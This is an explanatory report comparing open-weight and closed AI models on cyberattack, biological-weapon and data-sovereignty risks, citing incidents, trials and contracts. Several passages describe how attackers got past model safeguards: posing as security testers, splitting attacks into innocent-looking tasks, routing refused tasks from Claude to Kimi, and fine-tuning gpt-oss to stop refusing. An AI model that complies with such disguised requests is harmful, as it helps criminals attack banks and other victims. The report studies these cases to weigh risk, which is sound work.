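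The lack of reports is evidence against predictions of an immediate disaster, since a collapse of hospitals or payment systems would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because a stolen password or a piece of malicious code does not show which model helped produce it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, notes that anyone who hacks with a closed model leaves a record with the provider, which can later reveal their methods and targets. He thinks fear of this had restrained attackers, and that GLM-5.2 freed them from it. If he is right, closed models will look worse than open ones in any count of known cases, because their misuse is easier to trace.

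The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to identify the model behind an attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and a team of specialists, but still could not tell which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was open or closed. It found out because OpenAI told it, which a criminal would not have done. Saxe also told ChinaTalk that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and that he knew of no American government body that tracks signs of that use.

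The silence is only weak evidence that no attack happened, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody carried out a serious attack with GLM-5.3 in those weeks, and a 20% chance that the public would have learned the model's name if they had. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of an attack only to about 44%. These inputs are invented, but anyone who draws a strong conclusion from the silence has to argue that attribution is usually quick and reliable.

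An attacker was already using GLM-5.3 when Lambert wrote. From late September to early October, the attacker broke into several South Korean financial organisations and stole data. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool developed in China, with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as its main model, and ran further sessions with GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The attacker also asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. Researchers think this was probably one person or group seeking money. They could identify the models because the attacker had carelessly left session histories in publicly accessible folders.

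The Korean case shows that at least some criminals were using the new open models, but not how much GLM-5.3 contributed or whether the attack depended on downloadable weights. The attacker probably reached V4.1 Flash through a reseller, which may have passed the requests to DeepSeek's own service.

A second case became public on October 21. CyberCartel, a criminal group that has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012, used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions, according to research by the security startup Straiker described in Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. The group stole passwords and customer data and got into some bank accounts. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that 400 is the number of targets, not the number of confirmed break-ins.

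Closed models carried out most of the attack. Grok gathered information about the targets, four agents running on Claude models looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation. The group got past the safeguards by claiming to be running harmless tests. SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that when Claude refused anyway, the system passed the task to Moonshot's Kimi, and if Kimi refused too, the system switched to malware.

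This arrangement comes closer than any benchmark to showing marginal risk in practice. The open-weight model's contribution is what the malware achieved with Kimi's help after Claude refused, minus what it would have achieved without that help. Nobody has published that figure, though Straiker may have the records to estimate it. As a closed provider, Anthropic was able to cut off the group's access once it received the report, while Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot.

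Misuse of closed models on this scale goes back at least a year. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government bodies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Tangermann reports in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test* that the group split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and it warned the victims.

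Other attacks still can't be attributed to a particular model. In October attackers combined one of the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, Hacktron reports. There is also some evidence that hackers intend to use open-weight models. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

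On October 30, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it and that he is not a security expert. He also conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry maintains software. He had originally claimed that an open Mythos Preview would have sped up attacks without changing their nature. That may well be right, but faster attacks still add marginal risk, and how much harm they do depends on whether the people who run old PHP sites and unpatched servers can respond faster too.

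## Do open-weight models make biological attacks easier?

AI models help beginners a great deal with written biology problems and much less with laboratory work. In the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in mid-2025, novices with access to leading models completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. This result is fairly reassuring about the models available then. Open-weight models are now more capable than those, and the public trials do not measure how much the newer models help.

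### Why biology is argued separately from hacking

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, and copying the fix costs almost nothing. The equivalent in biology may be a vaccine, which researchers must develop and test, factories must produce and clinics must give to millions of people. A contagious disease can also spread far beyond the attacker's target, so the worst outcome is much more severe. But a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill to act on a model's advice, whereas a model can write and run a software exploit by itself.

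This difference in speed is why Amodei worries, in his July post for Anthropic, that a model could help someone weaponise a virus years before a defence was ready. He thinks widely available materials might be enough. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, to show how long a defence takes even in the best case. If he is right, giving everyone the same model helps attackers long before it helps defenders.

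The argument depends on several premises, and people can accept some and reject others. It assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle for attackers, since that is the obstacle a model can remove. It also assumes that attackers can easily get the materials despite suppliers' checks, and that defenders can't prepare in advance, for instance by stockpiling treatments or detecting outbreaks early. Someone must also want to start a pandemic and be able to use the model well. For the argument to count against open weights in particular, closed models must withhold help that the open one gives. Amodei himself presents the asymmetry as a worry, not an established fact.

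A tiny probability can matter when the harm is this large. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 100,000, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The release would cause 100 deaths a year on average, but in almost every year it would cause none. A lack of attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety in biology than in hacking, where smaller attacks are frequent.

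### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled AI engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser.

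The researchers wanted to know whether the modified model would reach OpenAI's High level, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 because OpenAI had placed o3 below that level and was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average on a set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. The modified model was very good at written questions but fell well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser, so an attacker with a much smaller budget could probably achieve much of the same improvement.

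OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The modified version of gpt-oss generally scored highest, but often by small margins. On most tests, at least one existing model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. The researchers did not modify the other models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

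These results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged the added biological risk small, though not zero.

OpenAI had a stake in that answer, but it disclosed the study's weaknesses. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues also warned that small increases across several releases could bring open-weight models past the High level. Their result covers one model from August 2025, so the developer of a stronger model would have to repeat the study.

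### Written answers and laboratory work

Scores on biology questions are a poor predictor of what a person can do in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and computer tasks from eight collections of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices worked either with several AI models or with the internet alone, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four collections that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were evidently not using them as well as they could have.

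*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave half of them internet access and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

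The main outcome measured was success at all three central tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Nearly everyone expected AI to help much more than it did.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three central tasks: assumed by the researchers in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
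| All three central tasks: predicted by forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three central tasks: observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the three: observed | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from AI. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the central tasks. If the true success rate with the internet alone was 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate between about 1.6% and 17% for people with AI. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

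There were also signs of a benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but mid-2025 models are unlikely to have multiplied a novice's chances several times over.

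The participants' habits may partly explain this result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in text. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, so more practised users might do better.

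Other laboratory evidence is limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees without laboratory experience tried a basic exercise with bacteria. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were rare and either very small or short.

### What current open-weight models will answer

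In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but answered fewer of them than other Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, with only the refusals it was trained to give, and tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what each model's users face, but it does not separate out the effect of each developer's refusal training. CAISI also scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

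Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they can also remove the model's refusals.

Less is known about how good these models are at dangerous biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open-weight GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap in general scientific knowledge seems small, but these are ordinary science questions rather than tests of dangerous biology. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published in July was about hacking.

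Closed developers have become less sure that their own models are harmless. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. In a master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites this to argue that developers should specify which attackers their tests cover. These results do not establish that the models are dangerous. But CAISI rated the overall ability of the open-weight GLM-5.2 as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If the two are also similar in biology, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those that closed developers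 thought needed extra safeguards.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, because the same research can lead to a weapon or a vaccine. The scientists had disguised the purpose of their work, and one project seemed to be for a military research body, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic could not have detected this work if the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

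How much open weights help an attacker also depends on how strict the closed models are. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so an unrestricted model might have added little at that time. Anthropic has since restricted a wide range of biology questions on Fable 5. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion piece from July, notes that even simple biology questions send the user to a weaker model. As closed models become stricter, an unrestricted open model becomes more valuable to attackers, and also to vaccine researchers who can't get answers from closed models.

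### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics argue that models provide knowledge, which was already the easiest part of an attack to obtain. Much of it is in published papers, and an attacker still needs materials and tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and can hardly write down. The bench trial supports this view, because participants with AI did not clearly outperform a control group that had the same public information. AI Frontiers made a similar case in August 2025, adding that suppliers of biological materials can also block attackers. In July 2026, Semafor's columnist wrote that Chinese open-weight models still did not appear capable of much damage, though future ones might be.

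People who favour caution reply that novices may be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist already has the practical skills, can recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask next. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now do some biological design work by themselves and let experts try far more designs than before. If AI systems also learn to run automated laboratories, which GovAI considers possible, tacit skill will be less of an obstacle. This is still a forecast, and the trials of novices are not evidence for or against it.

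The sceptics' evidence also goes out of date quickly, which is a bigger problem for open weights than for closed ones. One of the bench trial's leaders wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, that the result had led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The post proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Companies could tolerate a somewhat higher risk between trials because they can tighten a closed model's safeguards after a bad result, but they cannot do this once the weights are published.

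A developer could instead wait for a trial before publishing, but this would take far longer than the roughly two weeks that Z.ai and Moonshot held back their latest weights. The bench trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four. Its $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle.

### What DNA screening can and cannot stop

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks help whichever model an attacker has, because good instructions are of little use without the materials. Effective screening would make the materials less widely available than Amodei assumes.

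Screening DNA orders works only when the supplier does it, and it does not stop a laboratory that can make its own DNA or already has a dangerous organism. Checking orders against known sequences is also less reliable for new designs that resemble none of them, so this method could become less effective as AI gets better at design. Customer checks mainly catch people with no good reason to order. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had professional backgrounds and might well have passed those checks.

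Active Site supplied the DNA, the other materials and an equipped laboratory, so the bench trial provides no evidence on how well screening works. Participants also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial could therefore have missed help that AI gives with planning and buying, but novices also avoided some of the hardest obstacles a real attacker would face.

Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos team both studied novices, and METR lists studies of expert teams among the harder ones still to come. The two larger trials compared AI with the internet, so they measured what AI adds. To measure what open weights add, researchers would have to give one group a current open-weight model with its refusals removed and another the best closed model with its safeguards on, then have both do harmless stand-in tasks.

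## Does a company give away its knowledge when it uses a closed model?

Supporters of open weights weigh these dangers against the control that a company gains by holding its own model. In July 2026 the heads of Palantir and Microsoft argued that a company using a closed model gives its supplier the knowledge that makes its business distinctive. The supplier receives some of that knowledge, at least for as long as it takes to answer a request. But the main suppliers promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, and there is no public evidence that they break this promise. A clearer loss is that customers cannot take a fine-tuned model with them when they leave, and a court or a foreign government may be able to obtain their records.

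### What Palantir, Karp and Nadella argue

On June 30, Palantir posted nine points about "AI sovereignty" on X. The first five are about ownership. Palantir argues that an institution's control over its AI decides its future, so it should keep hold of its data, stop mistaking heavy use of AI for progress, and control its weights. It says this is possible without giving up a competitive edge. In the point about weights, Palantir assumes that a fine-tuned model is, in the consultancy Artefact's paraphrase, a distilled form of the institution's memory, so whoever holds the weights also holds the advantage. The last four points are about whose technical judgement to trust.

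Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made the same case the next day in CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). He said American businesses believe that they get no value from the AI they buy and that the labs will get their intellectual property. He calls what they could lose their "alpha", an investors' word for an edge over the market. Karp was there to promote a partnership with Nvidia that lets government agencies run Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on their own infrastructure and keep full ownership of the tuned weights, according to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. But he told CNBC that a closed model could work too, if customers could find out whether the supplier keeps their data and whether it plans to enter their business.

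Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that a firm has no sovereignty if it cannot put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls. He said such a firm is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere" (quoted in Gray, *The Erosion of Corporate Sovereignty*). He predicted that "firm sovereignty" would become one of the year's most discussed topics, according to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026).

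On July 12 Nadella published a fuller version, "The Reverse Information Paradox", which PPC Land quotes at length. The title refers to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but once the seller has shown it, the buyer has it without paying. Nadella thinks AI puts the buyer in the seller's position, because a company has to reveal how it operates to get good work from a model. The company therefore gives up knowledge as well as money. He calls what it reveals "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents use, and above all the corrections people make when the model is wrong.

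If an insurer has 200 claims handlers and each corrects 20 drafts a day, they produce about a million corrections in a working year. These corrections would record much of what the handlers know about settling claims.

Both men's companies sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Palantir's software lets customers switch between models and run them in environments they control. Nolan (2026) points out in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells the private cloud environments and switching software that Nadella recommends. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies Nadella is warning about. According to CX Today, Palantir's revenue rose 93% in a year to $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and one of its executives partly credited demand for AI sovereignty. This growth is evidence that customers are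 worried, but not that anyone has taken their knowledge. Nadella's essay also does not measure how much value leaks.

A company loses its advantage in the way Karp and Nadella describe only if the supplier receives the company's data, keeps it, and learns from it, and the supplier or a rival then profits from what the supplier learned.

### What reaches the supplier, and what the supplier keeps

A company that uses a closed model has to send the supplier any text it wants the model to work on. The supplier's machines process every prompt, every document the customer's software attaches, and every result an agent sends back from a tool. Palantir's software sits between the model and the customer's databases, and Karp says it stops the model from touching the underlying data. This can limit what the supplier sees, but the supplier still receives whatever the software puts into a prompt.

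A company can keep its corrections from the model's supplier more easily than Nadella implies. If a claims handler tells the chatbot that its draft is wrong, the supplier receives the correction. But if the handler edits the draft in the insurer's own software, the supplier has only the original draft.

How much a company gives away depends largely on how it reaches the model. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most large enterprises reach closed models through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex. To study how people use their models, OpenAI and Anthropic use de-identified customer data from their consumer services and direct APIs, but not from those cloud platforms. Kahn also writes that the labs' policies rule out direct access to business customers' prompts and outputs. That claim is plausible for a model inside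 a cloud company's service, but too strong for a lab's own API, since the lab runs the machines.

The table gives the terms as Kahn, Fish (*Alex Karp was right*, 2026) and PPC Land described them in July and August 2026. Individual contracts can differ.

| | OpenAI, directly | Anthropic, directly | Closed model through Azure, Bedrock or Vertex | Self-hosted open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
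| Training on business data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Only if the customer opts in, for instance by giving feedback | Only if the customer opts in | Only by the organisation itself |
| Zero data retention | Needs separate approval | Needs separate approval | Depends on the cloud contract | The organisation decides what to keep |
| Research on de-identified use | Yes | Yes | No | No |

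The feedback exception matters because Nadella considers corrections the most valuable data. The documentation for a tool that connects Claude to HubSpot's marketing software lists feedback among the cases in which Anthropic may train on customer data. A company that wants to keep its corrections private should therefore tell staff not to use the feedback buttons, or switch them off if it can.

A model supplier's promise not to train on a customer's data does not cover the firms between the customer and the model, which have their own terms. In July 2026, for example, HubSpot published terms with one setting for whether it could train its AI on a customer's data and another for a feature that pooled participating customers' data into a shared commercial dataset. Customers objected, and HubSpot withdrew the terms within four days, PPC Land reports.

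Suppliers need some records to trace misuse, as Anthropic did with Chinese state-sponsored hackers in 2025. Zero retention gives honest customers more confidentiality but removes some of the monitoring that makes closed models safer than open ones.

### Whether the supplier learns from it

A supplier's model learns from prompts only if the supplier later trains on them, and its contracts with business customers forbid this by default. Nadella complains that model companies reserve the right to learn from customers' usage. His complaint applies more to consumer accounts and customers who opt in than to ordinary business contracts. But those contracts don't protect a company when an employee pastes a confidential document into a personal account.

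Fish, who runs a data company whose products work without the cloud, thinks there is a gap in the contracts. OpenAI promises not to develop its services with "Customer Content", which it defines as the customer's input and the output. But newer models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which the customer pays for but usually can't read. Fish compares this reasoning to a notebook of calculations about a client's business that a consultant keeps after giving the client the answer. If the reasoning is neither input nor output, he argues, nothing in the agreement stops OpenAI from training on it. He sees the same gap at Anthropic, and says that even zero retention does not guarantee that a supplier discards the reasoning.

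The ambiguity may be real, but it is weaker evidence than Fish suggests. Reasoning about a confidential forecast will usually repeat parts of the forecast, so a customer could argue that training on that reasoning amounts to training on the customer's input, which the contract forbids. Fish also cites Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese companies distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. But the benefit of distillation to a weaker model is weak evidence of how much a strong model would gain from its own notes on one insurer's claims. A large customer can settle the matter by asking for a contract term that treats hidden reasoning as output.

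Kahn found no evidence that labs take customers' intellectual property in the way Karp seemed to suggest, but outsiders would find it hard to detect. A company could put distinctive false facts into its prompts and check whether later models repeat them. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the lab had trained on the prompts, provided the company had kept the facts off the internet. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence that the lab hadn't, because a model can pick up a general skill from thousands of corrections without memorising any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic do have strong reasons to keep their promise, since they would risk lawsuits and much of their business revenue if an insider revealed that they had broken it.

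Nadella has a stronger case when he objects to limits on what customers can learn from a lab's models. He finds it ironic that labs train on public data under fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work, and then restrict customers who want to distil their models. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers own their outputs but may not be free to train any model they like on them. Nadella wants companies to demand that right. Without it, a company that has used a closed model for years could own a large archive of outputs and still be unable to use it fully to build a replacement.

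### Figma, Cursor and the fear of a supplier as competitor

The best-documented case of a lab entering a partner's market involves Figma, a design software company. Anthropic worked with Figma and its competitor Canva on a Claude design tool, and Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on Figma's board. Figma pulled out after learning that the tool would compete with its own product much more directly than it had understood. SmarterX's *Palantir's CEO Just Declared War on the Frontier AI Labs* reports that Krieger left the board three days before Claude Design launched in April 2026. Figma's chief executive later said at a private event that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid" about the tool's scope, according to Kahn, who cites The Information's reporting.

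Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic built the tool from Figma's prompts. If Anthropic learned anything private, the likelier sources were the joint project and the board seat, and Figma would have been just as exposed to both if it had run only open-weight models. Kahn notes that labs often learn much more from such "design partners", who test new models early, than from ordinary customers. The case gives companies a good reason to be careful about partnering with a lab, but it is weak evidence about how labs use customers' prompts.

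Two early investors in Palantir have made other allegations that are closer to Karp's claim but have less support. Jason Calacanis says Anthropic used data from Cursor, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, to develop its own coding product, Claude Code. Chamath Palihapitiya points out that Anthropic worked with Eli Lilly and other drug companies before announcing its own drug development programme, which Anthropic describes as a way to improve its scientific tools.

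A lab can tell from its billing records which customers buy the most tokens and how fast their use is growing. It can use this to judge which businesses are worth entering, so it might decide to compete with a customer like Cursor without reading any of its prompts. A promise not to train on customers' data doesn't prevent this, but self-hosting does, because the model's developer gets no billing or usage records.

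The labs also have a strong motive to expand. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, compares the $300 billion to $500 billion that the software subscription industry earns each year with the roughly $5 trillion that American knowledge workers earn in wages. He concludes that labs need to pursue all human labour to justify their valuations. Kahn thinks most large companies are still safe from direct competition, since Anthropic is not about to start farming or building aircraft. Both can be right, because a lab can take work from a company's suppliers and staff without competing with the company itself. Software firms are more exposed than manufacturers.

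A company's rivals could also benefit without the lab entering their market. If the lab trained a model on one insurer's corrections and sold the improved model to every insurer, the first insurer's competitors would benefit from its work. Nadella's argument best describes this kind of loss, though no public case of it is known.

### Courts and governments

A court can also order a supplier to hand over customers' records. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles without permission. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI had normally removed deleted chats and API data within about 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan and the ordinary API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements.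 OpenAI's duty to save new data ended that September. In November the judge ordered it to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million de-identified consumer chats.

OpenAI had to keep some business customers' data that it had promised to delete, even though those customers had no part in that dispute. A retention period in a contract therefore holds only if no court orders otherwise. Customers with zero retention were better protected because OpenAI had no stored records to preserve.

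The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, matters most to customers outside the United States. With a warrant or another valid order, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it holds or controls, wherever the data is stored. Data that a French insurer keeps in an American company's Paris data centre is therefore still within the law's reach. Nadella said in Davos that the data centre's location is the least important factor in sovereignty, according to heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*. He was talking about competitiveness, and he did not point out that Microsoft is itself under US jurisdiction. But under the CLOUD Act, too, the operator's nationality can matter more than the data centre's location.

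A court can order an insurer that hosts its own model to preserve and produce its logs. But the insurer then knows about the order, can contest it and can explain what the records mean. A supplier that receives such an order may have less reason to resist, and the order can forbid the supplier from telling its customer.

### An insurer's claims model

Suppose a European motor insurer has 50,000 settled claims, each with the file, the first decision and any correction by a senior handler. It sets aside 2,000 as a private evaluation, a test of whether a model settles claims as the insurer's best people would. It fine-tunes a model on the other 48,000 to draft settlements and flag possible fraud.

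| | Closed model, directly from the lab | Closed model in a private cloud | Open-weight model on the insurer's own machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past claims and corrections | Insurer keeps the originals; the lab receives a copy for training | Insurer keeps the originals; a copy sits in its cloud account | Only the insurer has them |
| New claims | The lab processes them and may store them for a time | The cloud company processes them; the contract can keep the lab from seeing them | Stay inside the insurer |
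| Tuned weights | Normally stay with the lab | Normally stay with the cloud service | Insurer has the file |
| Who could receive a legal demand | Insurer or lab | Insurer or cloud company | Insurer |
| What the lab learns from billing | How much the insurer uses, and when | Possibly total use, through the cloud company | Nothing |

The private cloud solves much of the confidentiality problem but hardly changes who controls the tuned model. Even a contract that made the insurer the owner of its tuned weights might give it little control. If the lab used a method such as LoRA, the insurer's knowledge would be stored in a small file of additional weights that works only with the original closed model, so the insurer could own the file and still be unable to use it. If the lab instead changed all the weights, giving them to the insurer would reveal most of its closed model, which the lab has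 strong reason to refuse.

With an open-weight model, the insurer has both parts and can keep running them, but it still depends on some suppliers. theCUBE Research notes that customers using Palantir and Nvidia's system depend on Nvidia's chips throughout. They also depend on Palantir. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* reports that France's foreign intelligence service dropped Palantir for a French rival. At least one government has therefore applied Palantir's sovereignty argument to Palantir itself.

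The insurer would lose little if a lab learned how it words its letters. But its fraud signals are worth protecting even if the chance of a leak is small, because a rival could use them to catch the same fraudsters and criminals could use them to avoid detection.

### What a firm can keep under any model

Most of the insurer's advantage may be in its claims, its corrections and the test it uses to check whether a new model is better, rather than in the weights. Its tuned weights become outdated when a better base model appears, and additional weights made for one model won't work on another, even if both are open. The insurer can reuse the claims, corrections and test with a new model, and it can keep them under all three arrangements, provided it saves the corrections in its own systems.

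Artefact makes this case for companies generally. It advises them to rent frontier models and own their data, fine-tuned weights, workflows and the software that connects them to whichever model they use. It argues that most organisations get most of the benefit this way, at a fraction of the cost of owning a general-purpose foundation model. Artefact sells advice on such projects, but Nadella says something similar. According to The Free Press Journal, he wrote in a June essay that the real opportunity is "not in picking the best model" but in building a learning loop on top of models. In July he urged companies to create private evaluations and to check that they could carry on if they lost any one model. This is softer than his position in Davos, where he defined sovereignty as control of the weights.

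The counterargument is strong against the fear of losing knowledge but weaker against the fear of sharing it. As Arrow saw, information can pass to someone else without leaving its owner, so an insurer that keeps every file can still lose its advantage if a competitor gets a copy. Even running a private evaluation on a closed model shows the supplier the questions. The insurer should at least keep the correct answers and mark the results on its own machines.

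How much a copy would help a competitor depends on how widely the knowledge applies. A claims handler's sense of which local garages inflate their bills is worth a lot to one insurer and almost nothing to another in a different country, but a general method for spotting staged accidents would be useful to both. Nadella describes what firms leak as knowledge of time, place and circumstance, a phrase he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and says that no one else can hold it. If that were true of everything they leak, firms would have little to fear.

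According to SmarterX, Roetzer thinks this is mainly a worry for government, defence, critical infrastructure and other regulated or sensitive industries, and that teams using AI for routine marketing need not share it. A single company can have both sensitive and routine work. The insurer could rent a closed model for customer letters and meeting notes and run the fraud model on its own machines, a mixed arrangement that Artefact recommends. It would then need staff and hardware for only one self-hosted model, and could choose a small one.

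## What happens when a supplier or a government cuts off a model?

A company that keeps its own data and corrections can still lose access to the model that uses them. In June 2026 a US government order cut off every customer's access to two of Anthropic's models, without notice, for more than two weeks. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model still had it, but most affected customers could more easily switch to Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, which stayed available. Holding the weights matters most to organisations, including many governments, that could lose a whole supplier or all the suppliers in one country.

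### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required US permission before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

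The government cited national security but did not publish its letter, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specifics. The order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did not keep these capabilities from foreign attackers, who could already download a model that had them.

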